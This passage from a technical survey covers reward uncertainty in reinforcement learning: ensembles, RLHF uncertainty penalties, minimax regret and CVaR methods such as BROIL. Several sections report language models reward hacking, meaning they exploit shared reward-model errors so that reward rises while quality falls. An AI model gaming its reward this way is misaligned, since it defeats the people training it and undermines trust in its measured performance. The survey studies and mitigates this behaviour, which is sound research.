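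*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general version of this limit for a panel of judges that score the same responses. If every judge gives a response 2 points too many, the scores are identical to those of accurate judges rating a response that really is 2 points better. No calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. Likewise, an error shared by all the sampled rewards can't be detected from their values alone.

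Their variance formulas show how little disagreement reveals. Suppose each of J judges makes an error c + u, where c is common to all of them and u is independent for each one. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

With five judges and Var(u) = 1, the expected disagreement is 0.8 whatever the common error c is. The variance of the average error is 0.2 if Var(c) = 0 and 1.2 if Var(c) = 1. Adding judges reduces only the part of this variance that comes from u.

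Detecting an error shared by the whole panel therefore requires information from outside it, such as the extra rankings in Breakout and Seaquest. The outside source has its own errors, and Afrin and Shihab show that random error in a single reference judge looks exactly like an error shared by the panel. Using two references with independent errors, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge, avoids this problem.

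*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) tests agents in grid worlds and simulated robots. It explicitly assumes, as methods of this kind must, that the expected size of the reward error is at most some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. A shared error can violate this assumption because it can be large where the measured uncertainty is small.

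### Uncertainty penalties in language-model training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then trains a language model to score highly on it. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. Even so, the language model often learns to exploit errors in the reward model, so its reward keeps rising while its responses get worse. A common remedy is pessimism, or lowering a response's reward when the reward model's estimate is uncertain.

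The simplest way to estimate uncertainty is with an ensemble. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Ensembles resisted reward hacking better than single models did, especially if their members came from different pretraining runs, but they still failed where all the members made the same mistake. For example, summarisers became too brief when rewarded for factual accuracy and too wordy when rewarded for quality, and assistants overused formulaic layouts.

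An ensemble gives several rewards for each response, and training needs one. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the usual ways of combining them from a single formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the distribution p of possible rewards with a worse one, at a cost proportional to how far it departs from p. The effective reward is then

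r̃ = −τ log E[ exp(−r/τ) ]

where τ (β in their notation) sets the adversary's cost. When τ is very large, r̃ is the mean of the ensemble. As τ approaches zero, it becomes the lowest reward in the ensemble. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², it is exactly μ − σ²/(2τ), which matches the common practice of subtracting a multiple of the variance.

Applying the formula to the returns of the Short route, as if they were the possible rewards of a response, gives:

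| τ | Exact effective reward | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| 10 | −16.3 | −11.0 |
| 1 | −39.0 | −43.2 |

Long's effective reward is −8 at every τ, so Short is better than Long at τ = 100 but worse at τ = 10. At τ = 1, the normal formula gives a value below −42, the worst return under any of the four candidates. Hahami and colleagues point out the same fault for ensembles that are far from normal.

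They propose setting τ equal to the weight of the existing penalty for moving away from the original model, so τ needs no tuning. They acknowledge that the two numbers serve different purposes and needn't be equal. Pessimism also doesn't follow from Bayes' rule alone, since their Bayesian derivation gives the same formula with both signs reversed, so that uncertainty raises the reward.

Bayesian last layers, an alternative to ensembles, give a normal distribution for each response's reward after one pass through the network. Like Bayesian REX, they keep a distribution over only the reward model's final weights, so they miss errors in the features. Ensembles are limited by their size instead, and with only five members, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%.

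Pessimism can delay over-optimisation, but its measured benefits vary widely. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model against several reward models and had GPT-4o-mini compare its responses with GPT-4o's. Before this training, the model won 14.6% of the comparisons. Their method, PURM, represents each response's reward as a normal distribution and penalises the response according to how much that distribution overlaps with those of other responses.

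| Reward used in training | Steps until the peak | Win rate at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean of five | 896 | 47.0% |
| Lowest of five | 896 | 50.3% |
| Mean of five minus half the variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles postponed the decline by 40% but hardly changed the best result. PURM improved both, but only with a suitable penalty. When Sun and colleagues made the penalty five times heavier, the language model failed to learn a stable policy. The win rates also depend on another language model's judgement, which may share errors with the reward models.

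*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty when choosing the best of several finished responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives uncertain rewards less influence on each training update and reports less reward hacking on three datasets. But *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a failure of ensembles. With several models as evaluators, the reward rose more smoothly than with one, and accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first. Accuracy later fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, as had also happened with a single evaluator. The language model had apparently found answers that every evaluator wrongly rewarded.

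*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a response lies from the original model's responses in the reward model's internal representation, and flags it if the probability of a distance that large is very low, for example below 1%. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked responses were consistently outliers, while normal ones stayed close to the original distribution. Because this method doesn't rely on disagreement between reward models, it can catch an error they all share, provided the response is also unusual. However, unusual behaviour can also be excellent, as the Breakout expert shows.

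### Why a penalty is not a bound

Under the posterior, a policy's true total return has a 5% probability of falling below the 5th percentile listed for it in the Atari tables. An uncertainty penalty changes the reward of a single response, usually by an amount the developer chose because training went well with it, so the amount does not imply any probability.

Averaging the penalised rewards over many prompts doesn't give a percentile of the policy's return. Suppose a policy gives short answers to half its prompts and long answers to the other half, and the only uncertainty is whether people prefer short or long answers. If the gain on one half always equals the loss on the other, the policy's average reward is certain, yet a penalty would lower the reward of every answer. When the standard deviation measures uncertainty, the average penalty on single responses is always at least as large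 as a penalty on the policy's average reward, because errors in different responses can cancel. But training favours responses whose penalised reward is still too high, so the penalised reward is not a safe lower estimate of the trained model's performance.

Afrin and Shihab come closer to a guarantee in the simpler case where a program draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. If v limits the variability of the average error, the expected loss in quality compared with the best of the K responses is at most

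2√(2v log K)

For normal errors, v is the variance of the average error. With 100 responses and Var(c) = Var(u) = 1, the limit is 8.6 for one judge, 6.6 for five and 6.1 for infinitely many. The limit doesn't cover responses outside the 100. Because v includes the error all judges share, nobody can calculate it from the judges' scores alone.

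## Choosing a policy when rewards are known only within limits

Most of the bounds so far need a probability for every candidate reward. Sometimes the analyst has no defensible prior and knows only limits, for example that a red cell costs between 1 and 20. These limits define a set ℛ of feasible rewards, and the analyst can judge a policy by its worst return or its worst regret anywhere in the set:

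maximin return = max over π of min over R in ℛ of V(π, R)

minimax regret = min over π of max over R in ℛ of [ V*(R) − V(π, R) ]

In the route example, the worst cases are as follows:

| Policy | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| Long | −8 | 4 |
| Short | −42 | 34 |
| Short with probability 4/38, otherwise Long | −11.6 | 3.58 |

Under maximin, the robot always takes Long. Under minimax regret, it occasionally takes Short, because this lowers the worst-case expected regret. If the robot takes Short with probability p, its expected regret is 4(1 − p) at r = 1 and 34p at r = 20, and no value of r in between gives a higher regret. The worst case is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 4/38 ≈ 0.105, which gives a regret of about 3.58, compared with 4 for always taking Long.

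That figure is an average over the robot's own random choice. If r = 20, the robot loses 34 on about one trip in ten and nothing on the others. For a robot that makes the trip once and could do serious harm, Long is arguably the better choice, because it never loses more than 4.

### How the two criteria differ

*Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Xu, 2009) gives a simpler example in which maximin and minimax regret disagree. One action is worth between 0 and 3, and another between 1 and 2. Maximin selects the second because it is worth at least 1, though it could turn out to be worth 2 less than the first. Minimax regret selects each action with probability one half, which limits the expected regret to 1.

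Maximin is often criticised for planning for the reward under which every policy does badly. Suppose the limits also allowed a reward of −10 for a white cell and −12 for a red one. Long would then return −80 and Short −44, so maximin would switch to Short, although Short still returns 34 less than Long if r = 20. Minimax regret would take each route about half the time, with a worst-case regret of 17.5. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer regret for this reason. It penalises a policy under a given reward only if another policy would have done better under the same reward.

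Regret has its own weakness, because it depends on options the robot never takes. Add a third route that crosses three red cells and no white ones. This route is best if r = 1, which raises Long's regret from 4 to 5. The minimax-regret policy never uses the new route, but its probability of taking Short rises from 0.105 to 0.132. The maximin choice is still Long. Regan and Boutilier mention that Leonard Savage, the statistician who first suggested minimax regret, did not endorse it.

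### Finding the policy

Regan and Boutilier describe a policy by how often, in expected discounted terms, it takes each action in each state. These frequencies f are the policy's feature counts if every state–action pair has its own reward, so the return is R · f. They assume that linear inequalities define ℛ, which makes it a polytope, a region with flat sides such as a box. The task is then to find the f with the smallest δ for which

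R · g − R · f ≤ δ for every reward R in ℛ and every rival policy g

This is a linear program, but with infinitely many constraints. Regan and Boutilier start with a few and add others as needed:

1. A master program finds the policy with the smallest worst regret against the reward–rival pairs listed so far.
2. A subproblem searches all of ℛ for the reward and rival that give this policy its largest regret.
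3. If the two regrets agree, the policy is optimal. Otherwise the new pair joins the list and the process repeats.

Suppose the search on the robot's floor starts with Short. Solving the subproblem gives r = 20 with Long as the rival, and a regret of 34. With only this pair listed, the master program picks Long, with a worst regret of 0. Solving the subproblem again gives r = 1 with Short as the rival, and a regret of 4. With both pairs listed, the master program picks Short with probability 4/38, which makes both regrets 3.58. If the analyst stops early, the master program's value is a lower limit on the minimax regret, and the subproblem's value is an upper limit on the current policy's regret. In tests on 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, the gap between these limits shrank very quickly at first.

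The subproblem is the slow part because it multiplies two unknowns, the reward and the rival's frequencies. Regan and Boutilier turn it into a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each action the rival could take in each state. This is feasible only for small MDPs. Allowing fractional values is much faster, and the resulting minimax regret was off by well under 10% on average. However, the errors understate the regret, which is acceptable for deciding what to ask a person next but not for a safety bound.

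Ordinary dynamic programming would be faster still, but it can overstate a policy's worst-case loss. It solves a task one step at a time, which would let the imagined adversary pick a new reward at each step. Suppose a robot must choose twice between one red cell and three white ones, and its policy takes red first and white second. At r = 1 the policy loses 2 at the second fork, and at r = 20 it loses 17 at the first. Step-by-step planning would add these losses to get 19, although no single value of r makes both choices wrong.

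### Why the problem is hard

Xu and Shie Mannor proved that even deciding whether a given policy's worst regret reaches 1 is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Their proof starts from a standard hard problem, which asks whether some numbers x₁, …, xₙ, each either 0 or 1, satisfy a list of linear inequalities. For each number, the proof creates a state with two actions worth −xᵢ and −(1 − xᵢ), and it includes the inequalities in the limits on the reward. These limits allow fractions, but the better of the two actions is worth exactly 0 only if xᵢ is 0 or 1. A policy that accepts a guaranteed reward of −1 instead of visiting these states therefore has a worst regret of 1 exactly when the original problem has a solution.

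For a fixed policy, the regret is the largest of several linear functions of the reward, so it peaks at a corner of ℛ. This makes the best policy easy to find when ℛ has few corners. An interval for r has two, so one linear program is enough. But a box with 50 unknown rewards has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵, which is too many for this approach.

In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) study finite lists of MDPs that may differ in both rewards and transition probabilities. They require deterministic policies and prove that finding even a single one that minimizes worst-case regret is NP-hard. Their exact algorithm, KAPS, divides the possible policies into groups and discards any group that can't contain a policy better than the best found so far.

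KAPS can also prepare several policies for cases where someone will identify the true MDP before deployment, but too late to design and approve a new policy. Across the benchmarks, adding a second policy reduced the worst regret more than adding any later one, often to nearly zero. In the route example, the best single deterministic policy is Long, with a worst regret of 4. Preparing both routes reduces this to zero if the robot's owner can say whether the penalty for red is above or below 3.

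### Policies that could be optimal

A rival policy is relevant only if it is best under some feasible reward. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) list these "nondominated" policies in advance. The subproblem then becomes a small linear program for each policy on the list. Solving these programs took roughly a tenth as long as solving the mixed-integer version on MDPs with three to seven states.

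Regan and Boutilier's algorithm for compiling the list, πWitness, starts with the best policy for an arbitrary reward. It then changes a listed policy's action in one state and looks for a feasible reward under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. If there is one, the algorithm adds the best policy for that reward. Regan and Boutilier prove that such a change exists whenever the list is incomplete, so the search can't stop before the list is complete.

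The length of the list depends mainly on how many numbers describe the reward. With a two-part reward, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average from 3.5 policies to 11.3. With 64 states and a varying number of reward dimensions, the averages were:

| Reward dimensions | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
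| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A partial list of policies may be enough. Suppose that for every feasible reward, some policy on the list has a return within ε of the optimum. The calculated minimax regret is then at most ε too low, and the resulting policy's true worst regret is at most 2ε above the minimum. In a test with 256 states and six reward dimensions, a list of 500 policies brought the relative error below 2%. Finding the policies took less than two hours, and each regret calculation then took under 0.4 seconds. However, any error from omitting policies makes the regret look smaller than it is. If the list for the robot's floor contained only Long, Long's worst regret would appear to be 0 instead of 4.

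Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, compile the list faster by dividing the feasible rewards into regions with flat borders. Each nondominated policy is optimal in one region. On the robot's floor, Short is optimal in the region from 1 to 3 and Long in the region from 3 to 20. The algorithm calculates the borders of the current region, then finds the best policy for a reward just beyond each border. The work for each region doesn't depend on how many policies are already on the list, whereas every new policy adds a constraint to πWitness's linear programs. The total time is therefore proportional to the number of nondominated policies.

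A quicker, approximate version follows random straight lines across the map. With 64 states and four reward dimensions, it came within 5% of the minimax regret in 26 seconds, while πWitness took 243. It needed 730 policies, ten times as many as πWitness, because it has no rule for finding the most useful ones first.

### Narrowing the limits with questions

If the minimax regret is too high, the analyst can ask the person about the reward. Regan and Boutilier's 2009 method uses questions of the form "is r(s, a) ≥ b?", where b is the midpoint of the current interval for that reward, so either answer halves the interval. People find it hard to put numbers on rewards, but the analyst can pose the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

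On the robot's floor, the first question would be whether the penalty for a red cell is at least 10.5. If the answer is yes, Long is certainly the best route and the regret is zero, although the penalty could still be anything from 10.5 to 20. If the answer is no, the minimax regret falls only from 3.58 to 3.16. A person whose true penalty is 1 would have to answer four questions to establish that Short is best. Asking whether the penalty is at least 3 would establish this with one question, but the midpoint rule ignores where the best policy changes.

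Regan and Boutilier compare two ways to choose which reward to ask about. One chooses the reward with the widest interval. The other, "current solution", multiplies each interval's width by how often the current policy or its worst-case rival uses that state–action pair, and chooses the reward with the largest product. If neither policy uses a pair, learning its reward can't reduce the current regret.

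In 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each, current-solution questions brought the minimax regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was nearly optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions served to prove it. Most pairs received no questions, while a few needed as many as eight. At the end, the intervals still had 68% of their original total width. Asking about the widest interval reduced the width to 16% but lowered the regret more slowly. The current-solution rule with minimax regret also produced better worst-case returns than planning and asking by maximin, except at the very start.

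In a second test, the task was to allocate three units of computing resources between two servers. It had 90 states and 10 actions, and therefore 900 rewards. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the rewards. With maximin, the same rule for choosing questions covered 68% of them.

In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier update the list of nondominated policies between questions, because each answer can rule some out.

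These experiments assume that every answer is correct. One wrong answer permanently excludes the true reward, and the chosen policy may then have regret under that reward even when the calculated minimax regret is zero. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) allows for error by modelling preferences between trajectories probabilistically, as Bayesian REX does. The method compares trajectories from a reference policy with trajectories from the best policy for the current corrected reward. The total regret stays bounded if both policies could still be optimal and the difference between them is uncertain enough to be informative.

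### Improving on a demonstrator

A demonstration can also serve as a baseline instead of as evidence about the reward. In Syed and Schapire's method, the robot chooses a policy and an imagined opponent then chooses the weights that make it look worst relative to the demonstrator:

v* = max over π of min over w of [ w · μ(π) − w · μ_E ]

The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. This is the maximin criterion applied to the margin over the demonstrator. The value v* can't be negative, because the robot could always copy the demonstrator. With enough demonstrations, the method guarantees with high probability that

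V(π) ≥ V(demonstrator) + v* − ε

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm performs close to the demonstrator's level, even when the demonstrator does badly. The guaranteed advantage over the demonstrator, v*, comes from knowing the sign of each feature, that is, whether more of it is good or bad. Suppose a demonstrator crosses ten white cells and one red one. Long crosses fewer of both, so it is better by at least 1 whatever the weights are. If the demonstrator takes Long, no policy has a guaranteed advantage, and the robot takes Long too. When the sign of a feature is uncertain, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. If every feature is paired with its negative, v* is zero and the robot imitates the demonstrator.

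The MWAL algorithm repeatedly finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator. The final policy picks one of these policies at random and follows it throughout. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 8 features to 16 requires a third more rounds.

Syed and Schapire tested both algorithms in a driving simulator where speed is good and collisions and leaving the road are bad:

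| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL with no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

MWAL improved on both demonstrators, but it caused more collisions when trained on the fast one than when trained without a demonstrator. If only speed counted, slowing down would have made it score worse than the fast demonstrator, and the worst-case margin over the demonstrator penalises this possibility. Without a demonstrator, the algorithm maximises its worst-case return.

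### Is the worst case too cautious?

Xu simulated a machine that becomes more expensive to run as it wears out, with running costs known only within ranges. At each of 20 stages, a policy either replaces the machine or keeps it running. Planning for the highest possible costs was too conservative even when every true cost fell in the upper half of its range. Giving the expected costs a weight of 0.9 and the worst ones 0.1 produced a policy that was much less sensitive to errors than one that ignored the uncertainty, and its average cost was only a little higher. Xu and Mannor developed a method that finds all the efficient compromises of this kind when only the rewards are uncertain.

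However, such a compromise reintroduces a prior. If r = 1 is the expected penalty for red and r = 20 the worst, the robot makes the same choice with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 as it would if it believed those were their probabilities. With these weights it takes Short. It switches to Long once the weight on r = 1 falls below 34/38, or about 0.89. Percentile criteria, which the next section covers, are also less pessimistic but need a distribution over rewards.

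Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, defend using the worst case by arguing that they have no such distribution and know only that the true reward lies in the feasible set. They call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the evidence. If it is too high, the analyst has to collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee. Uninformativeness also depends on what the reward is used for. It is 3.58 for choosing a route and 19 for estimating how much better Short is than Long. That difference lies between −34 and 4, so the safest estimate is the midpoint, −15, which can be off by as much as 19.

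A worst-case guarantee also covers people whom a posterior bound can leave unprotected. In the earlier example of a robot sold to many households, the minimax limit of 3.58 on expected regret holds even for the 5% of households with r = 20. If the original probabilities are right, the minimax-regret policy has only a slightly higher mean regret than Short, at 2.84 compared with 2.3.

The guarantee still depends on the limits the analyst sets, though regret can be less sensitive to them than return. Raising the upper limit on r from 20 to 100 increases the minimax regret only from 3.58 to 3.92, and with no upper limit it is 4. If Long also crossed one red cell, its worst return would fall without bound as r grew, but its regret would never exceed 5.

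Researchers have recently begun to apply worst-case regret to learned reward models. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers true rewards that have a given correlation with the learned one. For cases where the assumed correlation may be wrong, the paper suggests minimising the worst regret over a range of correlations as a next step.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) minimises the worst-case regret over a set of rewards around the learned one. Suppose a reward model scores two responses 1 and 0, and each score could be wrong by up to 1. The worst-case regret is 1 for always giving the first response and 3 for always giving the second. Giving the first 75% of the time lowers the worst-case expected regret to 0.75. If neither score could be wrong by more than 0.5,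 the ranking couldn't reverse, so always giving the first response would be the right choice.

The paper analyzes each prompt separately, which simplifies the calculation but lets the adversary choose a different error for every prompt. If the reward model's errors follow a common pattern, such as scoring long answers too high, the resulting limit is still valid but higher than necessary. Step-by-step planning overstated the loss at the two forks for the same reason.

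## Optimising a policy against the worst part of the posterior

Minimax methods protect against every reward within the limits, however improbable. An analyst who trusts a posterior can be more selective and look for the policy that does best in its worst few per cent. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, do this with a percentile criterion. For a chosen probability η, the task is to find the policy π with the highest return y for which

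P( V(π, R) ≥ y ) ≥ η

This return y is the VaR of the policy's return at α = η. In the route example with η = 0.95, the VaR is −8 for Long and −14 for Short, so the robot takes Long. With η = 0.85, the VaR for Short is −6, so the robot takes Short.

### When the percentile problem is tractable

The problem is tractable if the rewards have a joint normal distribution and the transition probabilities are known. A policy's return is then normal as well, because it is a weighted sum of the rewards. Let w̄ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the reward weights, and let z be the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability η. A policy with feature counts μ then guarantees

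y = w̄ · μ − z √(μᵀ Σ μ)

When η is at least 0.5, maximising y is a second-order cone program, a convex problem that standard software solves efficiently. When η is below 0.5, z is negative, so y increases with uncertainty.

The best policy may be a mixture. Suppose two routes each have a mean return of −5, with independent standard deviations of 2. At η = 0.95, either route alone guarantees −8.3. Choosing between them by coin toss keeps the mean at −5 but lowers the standard deviation to 1.4, which raises the guarantee to −7.3. As with minimax regret, the −7.3 is an average over the coin toss.

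Posteriors over rewards are rarely normal, and optimising a percentile is NP-hard for general distributions. Part of the difficulty is deciding which rewards to ignore. With 100 equally likely rewards and η = 0.95, a policy can do arbitrarily badly under any five of them without lowering the percentile, and there are about 75 million ways to choose the five.

Mixing two good policies can also produce a bad one, so gradual improvement may get stuck. Suppose policy A returns −100 under one reward, which has a probability of 4%, and 0 under all others. Policy B does the same under a different reward with the same probability. At η = 0.95, each policy guarantees 0. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected return of −50 under either bad reward. These rewards have a combined probability of 8%, so the mixture guarantees only −50. CVaR instead ranks the mixture above A and B, because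 the average over the worst 5% is −50 for the mixture and −80 for either policy alone.

Regan and Boutilier object that the percentile approach in Delage and Mannor's *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (2007) is neither fully Bayesian nor a bound on performance. Both criticisms have some merit. A Bayesian would normally weigh every outcome by its probability, whereas a percentile doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. And a guarantee of −14 with probability 0.95 doesn't exclude a return of −42.

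But the minimax bound is conditional too, since it holds only if the true reward lies within the limits, and nobody has to state how likely that is. The first criticism is also weaker when beliefs are normally distributed. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) considers a risk-averse decision-maker with such beliefs about each policy's value. Under some further conditions, any policy that maximises their expected utility also maximises the mean minus some multiple of the risk. The formula for y makes the same kind of trade-off, with z as the multiple. The paper adds that no single multiple is right for everyone, but that taking it from a confidence level makes the result easier to interpret.

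Brown and Niekum lower the VaR of regret by hill climbing. They start with the policy that is optimal for the most likely reward and try every possible change to its action in a single state. They keep the change that most reduces the VaR at α = 0.99, and repeat until no single change helps. In a small grid with one demonstration, this turned a policy that treated red cells as only slightly worse than white ones into one that avoids red cells. However, the search can stop too early. For example, if a detour is worthwhile only when the robot turns correctly in two different cells, neither change helps on its own.

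### BROIL: a linear program for CVaR

Optimising VaR is computationally hard, so Brown, Niekum and Petrik optimise CVaR instead. Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), uses a single linear program to find the best policy for a set of sampled rewards.

Like Regan and Boutilier, they describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, and they write these occupancy frequencies as u(s, a). Non-negative numbers u are the frequencies of some policy if, for every state s,

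Σ_a u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′)

where p₀ is the distribution of starting states. The left side counts departures from s, and the right side counts starts there plus discounted arrivals. The policy's return under a sampled reward Rᵢ is Rᵢ · u, which is linear in u.

For returns, where low values are bad, the general formula for CVaR becomes

CVaR_α = max over σ of { σ − Σ pᵢ max(σ − Rᵢ · u, 0) / (1 − α) }

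where pᵢ is the probability of Rᵢ, usually 1/N for N samples. The inner maximum isn't linear, so the program replaces it with a new variable zᵢ and requires that zᵢ ≥ 0 and zᵢ ≥ σ − Rᵢ · u. A larger zᵢ only lowers the objective, so at the optimum each zᵢ is exactly the shortfall below σ. The complete objective is

maximise λ Σ pᵢ Rᵢ · u + (1 − λ) [ σ − Σ pᵢ zᵢ / (1 − α) ]

over u, σ and z. Dividing each u(s, a) by the total for its state gives the probability of each action.

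BROIL applies each Rᵢ to the whole episode, so it doesn't overstate losses the way step-by-step planning does. It guards only against being wrong about the reward, not against bad luck in the environment, because each return is already an average over chance events.

The weight λ sets the balance between the average and the tail. With λ = 1, BROIL plans for the posterior mean reward, and with λ = 0 it considers only CVaR. Brown, Niekum and Petrik contrast a car that meets an unknown object on the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should assume the worst, but a mistake by the vacuum cleaner would matter little. Even so, a car that always assumed the worst might never merge onto a busy highway.

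### How λ and the baseline change the route

If the robot takes Short with probability p, its mean return is −8 + 0.6p and its CVaR at α = 0.95 is −8 − 34p. The objective is therefore

−8 + p(34.6λ − 34)

The robot takes Short only if λ is above 34/34.6, or about 0.983. Even a λ of 0.9, which may look nearly indifferent to risk, gives Long, because Short's loss in the tail is 34 and its average gain is only 0.6. The right λ therefore depends on the sizes of the losses in each task, so a value that worked well in one may be far too cautious or too bold in another.

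Putting weight on CVaR has the same effect as raising the probability of the worst rewards. At λ = 0.983, the robot acts as if r = 20 had a probability of 6.6% instead of 5%. An error of that size in the posterior would change the route of a robot that ignored risk.

The return can be replaced in the program by the margin over a demonstrator, which Brown, Niekum and Petrik call baseline regret. This means subtracting the demonstrator's return under Rᵢ from Rᵢ · u. Subtracting the best possible return under Rᵢ instead would give the CVaR of ordinary regret, and the program would still be linear. With the same four rewards and probabilities, the results are:

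| Quantity | Policy at λ = 0 | When the robot always takes Short |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Long | λ > 0.983 |
| Margin over Long | Long | λ > 0.983 |
| Margin over Short | Short | Every λ |
| Regret against the best policy | Short with probability 4/38, otherwise Long | λ > 0.983 |

As in the earlier comparison of baselines, a cautious policy favours whichever route is the baseline. For ordinary regret at λ = 0, BROIL gives the same mixture as minimax regret.

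### Tests of BROIL

In the first experiment, the agent has no demonstrations and plans directly from a prior. A factory machine passes through four stages of ageing, and at each stage the agent either replaces parts or does nothing. Replacement costs follow a normal distribution. The cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution, with a low mean and a tail that gets longer as the machine ages. Brown, Niekum and Petrik draw 2,000 rewards and set γ = 0.95 and α = 0.99. With λ = 1, the policy never replaces anything. With λ = 0, it always replaces parts in the fourth stage and sometimes in the second and third. Lowering λ from 1 slightly reduces expected return and greatly improves CVaR.

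The second experiment uses the earlier grid of white and red cells, where the most cautious policy optimised for return cut through red cells and the most cautious one optimised for the margin avoided them. The rewards come from Bayesian IRL with β = 10, and α is 0.95. As λ rises, the policy optimised for the margin takes more shortcuts. The cautious policy optimised for return also departs from the demonstration in one state, because β = 10 allows for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator. With a much larger β, this policy copies all the demonstrated actions.

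Brown, Niekum and Petrik compare these policies with those from maximum-entropy IRL and a linear-programming version of Syed and Schapire's maximin method. Maximum-entropy IRL matches the demonstrator's feature counts while keeping the policy's actions as random as possible, and the resulting policy sometimes cuts through red cells or moves away from the exit. The maximin policy avoids red cells but often wanders before leaving, because the method also tries to match the demonstrator's feature counts exactly. BROIL has a better mean and a better CVaR than either.

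That result is less informative than it looks. The comparison uses returns under the posterior samples, and Brown, Niekum and Petrik mention no separate test set. BROIL maximises a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR on its samples, so no other policy can beat it on both measures there. The maximin method was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for features whose signs are known. Brown, Niekum and Petrik withheld the signs because BROIL doesn't have them either, and without them the maximin method can only imitate the demonstrator.

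The program is fast to solve, taking an average of 119 seconds on a laptop for a 60 × 60 grid (3,600 states). An earlier CVaR method, for a known reward and random transitions, took two hours on a grid of similar size. The 119 seconds don't include sampling the rewards, which for a grid this large could take much longer than the optimisation.

### PG-BROIL: learning by trial and error

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, which a robot arm doesn't have. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, optimise the same objective by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a policy's parameters a little at a time. Each round of their method, PG-BROIL, has four steps:

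1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score these trajectories under every sampled reward to estimate the returns vᵢ.
3. Find the σ that maximises the CVaR formula. Only the values vᵢ need checking, because the formula is linear between them.
4. Adjust the policy in the direction Σ pᵢ ωᵢ ∇vᵢ, where ωᵢ = λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if vᵢ ≤ σ, and ωᵢ = λ otherwise.

Here ∇vᵢ is the direction that most increases the return under reward i. With λ = 0, the policy improves only under the rewards where it currently does worst. Extra rewards require more computation but no more experience, since the same trajectories can be used for all of them.

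The weights in step 4 are slightly wrong for a finite list of rewards. For Short at α = 0.9, the worst 10% consists of r = 20 and half the probability of r = 6, so each should have a weight of 0.5. Step 3 instead gives σ = −14, and r = 6 then gets a weight of 1. This error is negligible with thousands of samples, but Javed and colleagues' first tests use only a handful of rewards.

In one of these tests, a simulated robot can reach its goal by crossing a grey region of uncertain value. Entering the region is worth 50 with probability 40%, 40 with probability 30%, nothing with probability 20%, −40 with probability 5% and −500 with probability 5%. The average is +5, so with a high λ the robot goes straight through. At λ = 0.45 it partly avoids the region, and at low values it goes almost entirely around it. However, λ = 0 produced a policy with both a lower mean and a lower CVaR than λ = 0.2.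 Javed and colleagues attribute this instability to the sudden change in ωᵢ when a return crosses σ. They got similar results with the entropic risk measure, which has no such jump. Hahami and colleagues apply the same formula to reward models.

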